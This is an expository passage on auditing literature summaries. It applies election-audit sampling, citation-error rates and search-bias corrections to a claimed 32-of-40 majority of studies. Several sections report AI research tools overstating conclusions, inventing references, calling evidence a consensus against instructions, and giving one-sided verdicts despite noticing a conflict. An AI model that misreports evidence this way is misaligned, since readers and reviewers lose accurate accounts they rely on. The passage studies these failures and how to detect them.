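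A checker who cares only about the majority can check fewer rows by skipping those marked "contrary". If at most 20 studies support the treatment, at least 12 of the 32 rows marked "supports" must be wrong, and six clean rows drawn from those 32 are enough. With 24 rows marked "supports", the number to check falls from 21 to 12, and with 22 it falls from 31 to 17. However, the checker won't notice any supporting study that the summarizer recorded as contrary.

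A comparison check also shows which rows are wrong. A chart in Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) lists misread ballots as always identifiable when auditors compare individual ballots with their records, and as impossible to identify in a polling audit. A reader who wants to correct a summary, not just accept or reject its headline, therefore needs the source table even when the margin is wide.

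### What the source table must provide

Stark likens a comparison audit to checking an expense report. The auditor checks the addition, then compares a sample of the expenses with the receipts. For a summary, the auditor first recounts the rows. If the table has only 19 supporting studies, the recount alone refutes the claim.

The summarizer also has to finalize the table before the checker draws the sample. Otherwise the summarizer could correct the sampled rows and leave the rest alone. Lindeman and Stark describe a 2011 audit in Merced County, California. The auditors posted the recorded interpretation of all 7,120 ballots on a website before the audit started. Four people then contributed two digits each to the number that seeded the random draw. All 198 sampled ballots matched their records, and the audit stopped.

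Drawing row numbers from the source table is safer than picking papers from a folder. Fuller and colleagues analyse the election version of this problem, in which auditors draw a physical ballot and look up its record. If several ballots carry the same identifier, they can all match one record, and other records can then describe ballots that do not exist, which the auditors will never draw. Similarly, a checker who starts from the papers would miss an invented row marked "supports", but one who starts from the row numbers may draw it and find no paper behind it.

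For papers that can't be obtained, Stark's rule resembles IAASA's. He proves that an audit still meets its risk limit if the auditor treats each missing ballot in the way least favourable to the reported winner. A checker should therefore count an unobtainable paper marked "supports" as contrary.

### When a row is wrong

A wrong row can undermine the majority only if the error favours the claim. If the row reads "contrary" and the paper reports a benefit, correcting it makes the majority larger. SHANGRLA accounts for this by using each record's overstatement, the amount by which its score exceeds the true one. The outcome is right as long as the average overstatement is below half the margin. For the 40 studies, half the margin is 0.3, so 12 contrary studies recorded as supporting are just enough to make the claim false.

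Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit, auditors can stop after 4.8/m draws if they find no errors. Each record that turns an inconclusive ballot into a vote for the winner adds 1.4/m draws, and each one that turns a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner adds 7/m. For a claimed 80%, a check that finds no errors takes 8 papers. One inconclusive study recorded as supporting raises this to 11, and one contrary study recorded as supporting raises it to 20. Errors in the other direction reduce the number but don't fully cancel these increases, so a sample with many balanced errors gives less confidence than one with none.

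This rule assumes sampling with replacement, so for a list of 40 it requires more reading than necessary. An exact calculation is possible, but it has to account for any earlier check. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that repeated testing gives a wrong result additional chances to pass. Suppose a checker plans to accept the 32-of-40 claim if eight rows are clean, finds one contrary study marked as supporting among them, and decides to read five more. If 12 of the 40 rows were wrong, a sample of 13 would contain at most one of them only 3.3% of the time, so one error in 13 appears to meet the 5% limit. But a false majority could also have passed after the first eight rows, and the chance of it passing at either point is 5.9%, which exceeds the limit.

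Reading seven more rows instead of five keeps the total risk at 4.7%. A workable rule for this table is therefore to accept after eight clean rows. If exactly one of the eight is wrongly marked "supports", the checker reads seven more and accepts if all seven are clean. In any other case, the checker reads all 40 papers and replaces the summarizer's count with the true one.

### One trial reported in several papers

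All of these methods count rows, and a row may not be a separate study. Researchers often publish several papers from one trial, for example on different outcomes or after a longer follow-up. Suppose the 32 supporting papers come from 8 trials, with 4 papers each, and the 8 contrary papers each report a separate trial. The trials then split 8 to 8, and "most studies" is false. Every row is still correct, so a comparison check will pass however many papers the checker opens. A polling check will also pass, because 80% of the papers report a benefit.

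The checker can catch this by noting which trial each sampled paper reports. In the example, a random sample of eight papers has an 88% chance of including two from the same trial. Fuller and colleagues use the same idea to detect repeated ballot identifiers. It relies on the birthday paradox, the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. As a result, the sample needed to find widespread duplication grows only with the square root of the list's length. Isolated duplication is harder to find. If one trial appears in four papers and every other paper reports a different trial, a sample of eight includes at least two of the four only 17% of the time, although duplication on that scale could not overturn a majority of 32 to 8.

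Asking for each trial's registration number in the source table is simpler. Software can then find repeated numbers across all 40 rows, and the spot check only has to confirm that the numbers are right. The summarizer should count each trial once, using a rule set in advance to choose which paper represents it. Without that rule, a trial with one favourable paper and three unfavourable ones could count as supporting the claim.

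### When most studies miss a real effect

Even a correct count of separate trials can support a false conclusion. Suppose a treatment works, but each of 40 equally large trials is underpowered, so small that it has only a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance. On average, 16 will find a significant benefit and 24 will not, so a summarizer who sorts by significance could accurately report that most studies find no significant benefit. A comparison check of 21 rows would confirm that report at a 5% risk limit.

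The same 40 trials contain overwhelming evidence that the treatment works. If a trial has a 40% chance of significance, the true effect is about 1.7 standard errors, a standard error being how far chance typically moves one trial's estimate. Averaging 40 such trials divides the standard error by √40, or about 6.3, so the combined estimate would typically lie about 11 standard errors above zero. Sorting the trials by direction would also have given a very different count, with about 38 of the 40 leaning towards a benefit.

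Counting by significance becomes less reliable as more research is done. The chance that most of these trials reach significance is about 17% with ten trials, 7% with 40, and under 2% with 100. A reader who relies on the count would grow more confident that the treatment fails even as evidence that it works accumulates.

Sorting by direction avoids this error, but 32 of 40 large trials could still favour a treatment whose benefit is too small for any patient to notice. Checking more rows marked "supports" or "contrary" will not reveal how small the benefit is. If each row also gives the trial's estimate and its standard error, the checker can compare those numbers with the papers, then combine them to test whether the treatment works and estimate how well.

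## Telling a slanted summary from a careless one

Suppose a checker opens five of the 40 papers and finds one that does not match its row in the table. This error is weak evidence that the summarizer slanted the table to favor the treatment, because writers with no such aim also get sources wrong.

### How often ordinary authors misreport a source

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations with the works cited. A quotation here means any statement attributed to a source, word for word or not. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong. The publications date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not improve over that time.

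In a serious error, the source usually does not support the statement at all. In one example, authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. In a minor error, authors wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

At those rates, five random checks of an ordinary medical article find a serious error 34% of the time and an error of any kind 60% of the time. If 30% of a summary's rows are wrong, which is enough to overturn a tally of 32 out of 40 when every error favours the treatment, five draws with replacement find an error 83% of the time. That is only about 1.4 times as often as in the ordinary article. If the wrong rows are all serious errors and the checker ignores minor ones, the ratio rises to about 2.4, which is still weak evidence.

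The 16.9% is also only a rough guide to the error rate in any particular article. Baethge and Jergas calculate that another study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate from 5% to 46%. Across that range, the chance of finding at least one error in five checks runs from 23% to 95%. Most of the 46 studies examined original research articles, so literature reviews may have a different rate.

### What counts as an error in an AI-written report

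Published error rates for AI systems run from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted.

The lowest rates are for citing sources that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited when answering research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so those pages probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate.

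These systems are from 2025, and the problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool to use while writing, dead links fell below 1%. Newer tools may also invent fewer references. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found no invented references in five literature searches and three written syntheses by tools running models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They did find one in another search, which they did not score because the tool had used the answer key.

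Citation support is a stricter standard than existence, because the source must also back the statement. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used an AI judge to grade 4,649 real citations that three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) gave for biomedical claims. The judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%. On the first judge's grades, the error rate is about 16% if partial support counts as correct and 63% if it counts as an error. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical claims backed by word-for-word quotes. The quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model, but few gave no support at all.

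*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures for three open-source research systems. Among sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had citations that supported them in reports by Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those by MS-Agent and 7.1% in those by TrajectoryKit. But a true sentence still fails this test if the system lost its citation on the way to the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced each failure to its origin and found that about 31% of AI-Q's failures and 11% of MS-Agent's were hallucinations, meaning that nothing available to the system fully supported the statement. The share was 95% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Hallucinations therefore made up roughly 13% of all the sentences that needed a citation for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit.

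A conclusion can overstate the evidence even when each citation supports it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents warranted, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested three tools on a literature they knew in full, 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Two experts found the syntheses largely accurate, but all three tools overstated how far the articles agreed. One wrote of "absolute consensus", although it had been told not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

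These rates don't show whether AI systems are more careless than the medical authors, whose rate was 16.9%, because no two of the studies defined an error the same way. A checker who wants a baseline for a particular summarizer has to measure its error rate with the same rule that the spot check will use.

### Counting which way the errors push

Evidence of slant has to come from the direction of the errors. For each wrong row, the checker notes whether correcting it would weaken the aggregate claim, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Correcting a wrong publication year would leave the claim unchanged, so the checker sets that error aside.

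If errors are equally likely to go either way, each one is like a coin toss. Five errors that all favour the claim then have a probability of (1/2)^5, or 1/32, about 3%. Statisticians call this a sign test. A single error in the other direction raises the number needed considerably, as this table shows for a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Errors against the claim | Total errors needed | Probability of a result at least this one-sided | Average checks at a 16.9% error rate |
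|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.5% | 47 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.3% | 65 |

The probabilities hold only if the checker decides beforehand how many errors to collect, since repeated testing adds chances of a false alarm.

A list of 40 papers is barely long enough for this test. If seven rows are wrong, which is close to the 16.9% rate, the checker would read about 26 papers on average to find five of them, and the list would not contain an eighth error. If only half of the errors have a direction, the average number of checks rises from 30 to 60. The test also has little power against mild slant. If 80% of a summarizer's errors favour the claim, all five errors will favour it only 33% of the time.

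A one-sided result doesn't make the claim false either. Suppose the checker reads 30 of the 40 papers and finds five contrary studies recorded as supporting. At the same rate, the ten unread papers would include one or two more, so true support would be about 25 of 40, and "most" would still be correct even though the table is slanted.

### Honest errors can lean one way

The coin-toss calculation depends on honest errors being equally likely in both directions, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

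Careless misreading would tend to make a true majority look smaller. Suppose 32 of the 40 studies support the treatment, and a summarizer misreads one paper in six regardless of what it found. On average, about 5.3 supporting studies would be reported as contrary and 1.3 contrary ones as supporting. Four errors in five would then work against the claim, and the chance that five errors out of five favour it is only 1 in 3,125. For this kind of carelessness, the figure of 1/32, which treats errors in either direction as equally likely, greatly understates the evidence of slant.

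But a careless summarizer may also write "supports" whenever a paper is hard to follow, because most of the others supported the treatment. Every error then favours the claim, although nobody meant to mislead. Ordinary citations have a similar problem, because an author usually cites a source to support a sentence, and if the source doesn't support it, the sentence looks better supported than it is. Without a source table that also lists contrary studies, a checker may find hardly any errors that could count against the claim.

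Authors may also misread papers in favour of their own thesis without noticing. Baethge and Jergas grade errors by severity, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often honest errors favour the author. If 80% of honest authors' errors favoured their own conclusions, all five errors in a sample of five would do so 33% of the time. That probability would fall below 5% with a sample of 14 errors, which would take about 83 checks to find at the 16.9% error rate.

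There is more evidence for AI systems, and it suggests that their errors often lean one way even when they have no apparent stake in the answer. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three tools sort the 102 weather articles into those that discuss the Spanish plume in substance and those that mention it in passing. All three correctly classified the 18 substantial articles. Of the 84 passing mentions, Claude Code wrongly called 34 substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. A coin-toss test would find overwhelming evidence of slant in each tool, although none had an obvious reason to exaggerate the plume's importance. When judging whether an article used the term for a current of air, the tools erred in different directions. Codex and Claude Code chose that meaning too often, and NotebookLM too rarely.

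Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that when language models were asked whether anyone had already studied a research question, their answers erred mostly in one direction, making new work sound old. He took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and kept those papers out of the search results. Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic claimed 43 times that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. When a question had been studied and the answering paper was available, the six systems said so plainly 88% to 100% of the time.

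Singha Roy and colleagues cannot determine whether errors more often overstate or understate conclusions, because their score penalizes conclusions that are too strong but not ones that are too weak. They do cite a 2025 study in which Peters and Chin-Yee examined about 4,900 AI-written summaries of scientific texts and found them nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralize.

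They also gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents that their original reports had cited, and told them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone did much less. Because the two changes together removed over half of the overstated conclusions, much of the overstatement was probably careless, even though it all errs in the same direction.

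The motive matters little to a reader who only wants to know how far to trust the 32 of 40, because one-way errors inflate the count whatever their cause. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the summarizer again. That person can check the summarizer's work on other questions, including some where the evidence points against a treatment. If its errors always exaggerate the majority finding, it has a habit of overstating. If they favour the treatment even where most studies are against it, that looks much more like a preference for the treatment. Pooling summaries also helps to collect enough errors to compare, since eight checks on each of ten summaries will find about 13 at the 16.9% rate. Comparing wrong rows still won't reveal whether the search for studies was one-sided.

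### When the checker is wrong

The test of direction also depends on how reliably the checker recognizes a wrong row. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas combined reported how well their raters agreed, with an average kappa of 0.73. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose each rater calls 17% of quotations wrong. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.83² + 0.17² of the quotations, or 72%. A kappa of 0.73 then means they agree on about 92%. Most of that agreement is on quotations that are plainly fine, and each rater would confirm only about 78% of the errors the other flagged.

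Raters seem to agree less as the judgment gets broader. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two people compared clinical claims with the quotes offered in support and reached a kappa of 0.85. In a study by Singha Roy and colleagues, two people judged whether a conclusion materially overstated a whole set of documents and reached 0.62. The tasks differ and each had only two raters, so the comparison is only suggestive. A high kappa also does not prove accuracy, because two raters can make the same mistake.

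A checker who misses some errors needs a larger sample. If 20% of the rows are wrong and the checker notices 70% of the errors drawn, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 20 random draws, compared with 14 if the checker noticed every error.

False alarms do more damage, because a single mismatch is supposed to prove the table wrong. If the checker wrongly flags just 5% of correct rows, 20 draws from a perfect table will produce at least one flag 64% of the time. A second reader who rechecks each flag can prevent most of these false alarms. If that reader makes mistakes at the same rates but independently, both readers will catch a true error only 49% of the time, so the check needs 30 draws. The chance of a confirmed false alarm then falls to about 7%. The benefit will be smaller if, as often happens, the same confusing paper misleads both readers. An easier safeguard is to ask the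 summarizer which passage the disputed row relies on.

A checker who suspects slant may also be quicker to see errors that favour the claim, which would spoil the test of direction. The checker can remove much of this risk by classifying each paper before looking at its row. Al Kalbani and colleagues took a similar precaution by hiding from their experts which tool had written each synthesis.

### Language models as checkers

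AI systems that overstate a paper in a report can often recognize the mistake later. Zyskind had the models check cited papers separately, with the full text where it was available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about how closely a paper matched a research question, a detection rate of 87%. They also rejected 15 of 245 correct claims, a false-alarm rate of 6%.

At those rates, a table of 40 rows with eight errors would produce about nine flags, seven of them real. A person could read nine papers instead of 40 and miss about one error. But a table with no errors would still produce two or three flags, so a flag cannot count as an error until someone reviews it. The rates may also be worse for difficult rows. The wrong claims concerned questions that differed from published work in at least two major parts or came from a distant field, which makes a mismatch easier to spot.

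Reviewing flags can take a lot of work. *GhostCite* (2026) used software to look for invalid citations in 56,381 papers, then reviewed all 2,530 flagged citations by hand, which took about a month. Of these, 51.4% were valid, 19.4% pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29.2% were invalid.

Numbers are a different problem because a wrong number may well appear somewhere in the source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents and compared them with the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

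Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a rule-based checker that also compares the words around the number with the place it came from. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right source. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The rule-based checker certifies only 23% of claims, though, and the annotators could trace more than half of the rest, so treating every uncertified number as an error would produce many false alarms.

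Models also use their checking ability less reliably when they have to weigh several sources at once. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of how many customers a company keeps. In the key condition, one source disagreed with the rest and backed its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the true width would be over 3 points. The model then had to give a single estimate.

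The models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they were shown the claim alone and asked to review the statistics. They did worse on other flaws, and none identified an impossible p-value in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. They also criticized every valid claim they saw, so a prompt that only asks for problems will always produce some. In the message thread, adding impossible statistics moved the models' estimates towards the dissenting source about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the interval looked suspicious but still relied on the source.

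Given a checklist of the exact statistical tests to apply, some models trusted the impossible figures less, but they also trusted valid figures less. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That label seems too harsh for GPT-5.4. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), its reliance on the dissenter fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the falls were 0.39 and 0.18. The successors to both models may do better.

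Models also handle mixed evidence poorly. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of fact-checked claims with evidence attached, and asked them to answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the models chose a side 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) to 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of the time, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 29.3%. They had all the evidence, and their instructions included three worked examples and a warning not to reduce a conflict to one side. With a neutral prompt that only named the four answers, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

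When Xu asked the models separately whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two of them recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side. This suggests they often notice a conflict and still give a one-sided verdict. The rates depend on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for the conflicting cases. The models also ran with reasoning turned off or minimized, and a model with more time to reason might do better.

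A checker who uses such a model to sort 40 papers into "supports" and "contrary" could therefore end up with mixed studies in either column. When Xu had the models analyse each claim piece by piece before answering, three of the four picked a side less often. But this corrected only about half of the errors, and some of the gain came from calling one-sided evidence conflicting. It would be safer for a person to read every paper in which the model finds evidence on both sides, whatever verdict it gives.

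## Studies left out of the summary

A study that the summarizer leaves out has no row in the source table. A checker can therefore correct every wrong row and still accept a false claim about what most studies found.

Suppose the pool contains 80 studies of the treatment, of which 40 support it and 40 do not. The summarizer cites 32 of the supporting studies and 8 of the others, describes each correctly, and writes that 32 of 40 studies support the treatment. The claimed share is 80% but the true share is 50%, so it is false that "most studies" support the treatment. A comparison check has no power to detect this, even if the checker opens all 40 cited papers, because each one matches its row. A polling check also fails, because 80% of the cited papers do support the treatment. A 5% risk limit applies only to the list from which the checker draws, so here it covers the claim about the 40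 cited studies but not the claim about all 80.

Anyone who has the whole pool of studies can easily see the omission. If someone picked 40 of these 80 studies at random, the chance of getting 32 or more supporting ones would be about 1 in 17 million.

### Drawing from a pool the summarizer did not choose

Auditors' standard answer to this problem is to start from the source documents and look for matching entries in the accounts, which can reveal transactions that nobody recorded. Checking in the other direction, from entries to documents, can reveal false entries. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, states that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, and directs auditors to select from a source that includes them. For example, shipping documents can reveal sales missing from the accounts, and later payments to suppliers can reveal missing purchases.

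To look for studies left out of a summary, a checker can start from a list that the summarizer did not compile, such as a trial registry, a funder's list of grants, or the results of a search that the checker runs under a rule written down beforehand. The checker draws studies from this list at random, reads them, and counts how many support the treatment.

Some contrary studies will turn up even if the claim is true, so the checker needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If 80% of the pool supports the treatment, the probability that at most five of ten draws do is the sum of C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k) for k from 0 to 5, which is 3.3%. If the true share is 50%, the same outcome has a probability of 638/1,024, or 62%. Larger samples do better:

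| Studies drawn from the pool | Alarm if this many support the treatment | False-alarm rate | Power when the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 62% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3.2% | 87% |
| 30 | 19 or fewer | 2.6% | 95% |

These figures assume that the checker puts each study back before the next draw. Setting drawn studies aside instead improves the figures slightly. With 20 draws from 80 studies, the false-alarm rate falls to 1.5% and power rises to 90%.

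Milder omission is much harder to detect. If 52 of the 80 studies (65%) support the treatment, 10 draws raise an alarm only 25% of the time, and 20 draws do so 40% of the time. It is still true that "most" studies support the treatment, but 80% is an exaggeration.

A checker who has already verified the cited rows can save a lot of reading by drawing only from the uncited studies. If 80% of the whole pool supported the treatment, 32 of the 40 uncited studies would support it, but only 8 do. If the checker draws seven studies and raises an alarm when three or fewer support the treatment, the false-alarm rate is 3.3% and the power is 97%.

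The checker can also look up whether each drawn study is cited. If the summarizer claims to include every relevant study, one missing study refutes that claim, and five draws from this pool will include one 97% of the time. But a missing study doesn't prove cherry-picking, since a summarizer may cite only some studies to save space. A link between a study's result and its absence is stronger evidence. Suppose 20 draws yield ten supporting studies, eight of them cited, and ten contrary studies, two of them cited. If the summarizer had chosen studies without regard to their results, a split at least this favourable to the treatment would occur about 1.2% of the time.

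Fu and Schneider suggest that an editor could detect cherry-picking by having an AI system synthesize several samples of the literature and checking whether the answer holds. This works if the samples come from the pool, but samples of the summarizer's own 40 references would keep giving an answer of about 80%. They also suggest using AI search tools to look beyond the authors' references, which can bring in the missing studies.

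### How contrary studies go missing

Omission on this scale happens in published research. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the claim that muscle fibres in patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis produce the protein beta amyloid, which damages the fibres. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim, along with the 675 citations they gave for it. He then compared ten papers that reported experimental data, four supporting the claim and six weakening or contradicting it.

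The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. A checker who drew citations at random would therefore pick a supporting paper 94% of the time, compared with 40% for one who drew from the ten papers at random. The supporting evidence was also more limited than four papers might suggest, because all four came from one laboratory and two probably reported mostly the same data.

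The same laboratory had produced two of the contrary papers, so Greenberg concludes that the bias was against the findings, not the people who reported them. The laboratory never cited the data in one of those two papers again, although it cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times. When he simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the equivalent contrary findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities, according to an algorithm that ranks papers by their citation links. He did not test whether the claim is true, and a single case he selected can't show how common such bias is.

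*Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found a milder effect in research on another topic, bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Authors were 1.5 times as likely to cite papers that reported harm as papers that did not. At that ratio, about 60% of the papers cited from an evenly split pool would report harm. In the pool of 80, the summarizer was four times as likely to cite a supporting study as a contrary one.

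Studies can be left out without any intention to mislead. Greenberg thinks many authors may not have known about the contrary data, because no review article mentioned them. About 95% of the citation chains in his network passed through four reviews by one research group. A checker who built a pool by following the references in those reviews would probably miss the same papers.

Authors may leave out a contrary study even when they know about it. The speaker in the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders, but failing for a year or two to mention a fourth study with very different results. The speaker had worked with the fourth study's authors, yet noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

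### How early findings steer an AI system's search

An AI system can assemble a one-sided reading list even if it starts with no view. If the first document it opens supports a treatment, its next query may resemble that document and return more supporting studies, and the system may stop before it finds a study that disagrees. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect and tried to correct for it in *Search Shapes Conclusions*.

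The researchers fixed a pool of documents for each question and scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). Their target is the average score over the whole pool. On this scale, the pool of 80 studies averages 0, while the 40 cited studies average 0.6, which matches the margin the summarizer claimed.

In one experiment, a public AI research tool called Open Deep Research investigated 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset that links claims to documents supporting or undermining them. The tool searched the same documents under two rankings, one with supporting documents first and the other with opposing documents first. Each pair of runs started with the same query. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had opened different sequences of documents. After two documents, the average score of what the tool had read differed by 0.58 between the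 two rankings, equivalent to about 29 percentage points of support.

### Correcting for what the search favoured

A checker who knows how likely the system was to open each document can give more weight to those it was unlikely to open. Suppose an AI system searching the pool of 80 opens any given supporting study with probability 0.02 and any given contrary one with probability 0.005. It then opens a supporting study 80% of the time, and the average score of what it reads tends towards 0.6.

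The correction divides each study's score by the size of the pool times the probability of drawing that study. In a pool of 80, a supporting study gets a weight of 1/(80 × 0.02), or 0.625, and a contrary one gets 1/(80 × 0.005), or 2.5. The expected corrected score is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is the true average of the pool. A checker who draws studies uniformly at random doesn't need this correction, because every weight is 1.

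Xiao and colleagues add two refinements. Their method first predicts every document's score without opening it, then uses the documents that the system does open to correct the prediction. It also allows for early stopping. If the system had only a 50% chance of reaching its third search, whatever it finds there counts double. The full estimate is

m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

where m̄ is the average predicted score over the N documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of searches. For each opened document, Y is the actual score, m is the predicted score, p is the probability of choosing that document and s is the probability of reaching that search. They prove that this estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are poor. The proof requires correct probabilities and some chance of opening every document and reaching every search.

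An estimate from a single short search can still be far off. In the example, a system that opens four documents has a 41% chance of seeing no contrary study, which gives an estimate of 0.625. If it opens three contrary studies, the estimate is −1.72, which is outside the scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore pull the estimate towards the average prediction in a method they call CESS, keeping about half of the correction in their main experiments.

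The test used 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews, each with a pool of about 16 studies. Two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched each pool for four rounds. The table compares these results with those for Open Deep Research after two documents. "Error" is the average distance between the estimate and the pool's true score, and "order effect" is how much the estimate changes when opposing documents come first instead of supporting ones.

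| Estimate | MS2 error | MS2 order effect | PERSPECTRUM error | PERSPECTRUM order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction only, nothing read | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced the error by 9% on MS2 and by 60% on PERSPECTRUM. The PERSPECTRUM result is weak evidence for the correction, because predicting the scores without reading anything achieved about 97% of that improvement. On MS2, the full correction was slightly worse than averaging the documents read, so the 9% gain depended on applying only part of the correction.

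Longer searches gave mixed results. After up to ten rounds on PERSPECTRUM, CESS had an error of 0.310, compared with 0.411 for the average of the documents read. But giving every question the same score, taken from a separate set of questions, reduced the error to 0.279. CESS also put the evidence on the wrong side, or wrongly called it balanced or one-sided, in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the document average. Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler method that pulls estimates towards a fixed prediction without using the probabilities. At equal accuracy, CESS had a smaller order effect in 10 of 28 settings, and there was no detectable difference between the methods in the rest. At an equal order effect, CESS was more accurate in 3 settings and less accurate in 10.

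A checker also can't use a corrected estimate to measure how much a particular search habit slanted the reading. If the correction works perfectly, it gives the same answer whether supporting or opposing documents came first, even though the system read very different things. To measure the habit's effect, the checker has to change the habit and run the search again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, replacing the system's choice of documents with a random one, its decision to stop with a fixed ten rounds, or both. When they repeated a question, the effect of document choice was fairly consistent (a correlation of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect consistency), but the effect of stopping was not (about 0.10). A few reruns would therefore reveal little about whether a system stopped too early on one question.

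### Documents that nobody can reach

No weighting can recover a document that had no chance of being opened. For such cases Xiao and colleagues replace the single estimate with a range. If a share ρ of the pool is out of reach and the reachable documents average θ, the average for the whole pool lies between

(1 − ρ)θ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ + ρ

The lower end is the value if every unreachable document opposes the claim, which matches the earlier rule of counting an unobtainable paper as contrary, and the upper end is the value if they all support it.

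Suppose a checker's own search finds 60 of the 80 studies in the pool, of which 36 support the treatment and 24 are contrary. Depending on the 20 missing studies, anywhere from 36 (45%) to 56 (70%) of the 80 could support the treatment, so reading all 60 would not settle whether "most" is true. Random draws from the 60 would also have less power against the claimed 80% than draws from the full pool, because the share of supporting studies among the 60 is 60%, which is closer to 80% than the full pool's share. Power would fall from 62% to 37% with ten draws and from 87% to 58% with 20.

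The same reasoning gives readers a quick test of a cited list. If 32 of 40 cited studies support a finding, they are a majority of all relevant studies as long as fewer than 24 are missing from the list. A reader who knows the field may be able to judge whether 24 missing studies is plausible, even without finding them.

When many documents are out of reach, the range reliably contains the true score but is too wide to be much use. In one simulation by Xiao and colleagues, only 3.6% of the documents were reachable on average. The range contained the true score in all 16,000 cases, but it covered about 96% of the scale on average.

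On the open web, nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, so ρ is unknown. A checker can only try several values and see when the conclusion changes. Search engines also don't normally publish the probability that a given page will appear. Xiao and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the web search tool with a fixed collection and recording every probability. They describe their target as a property of that collection, not of the open web or of the truth about the question. Their experiments show that document order can change what an AI system reads, but they cannot measure how one-sided its ordinary web searches are.

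### One model and two reading lists

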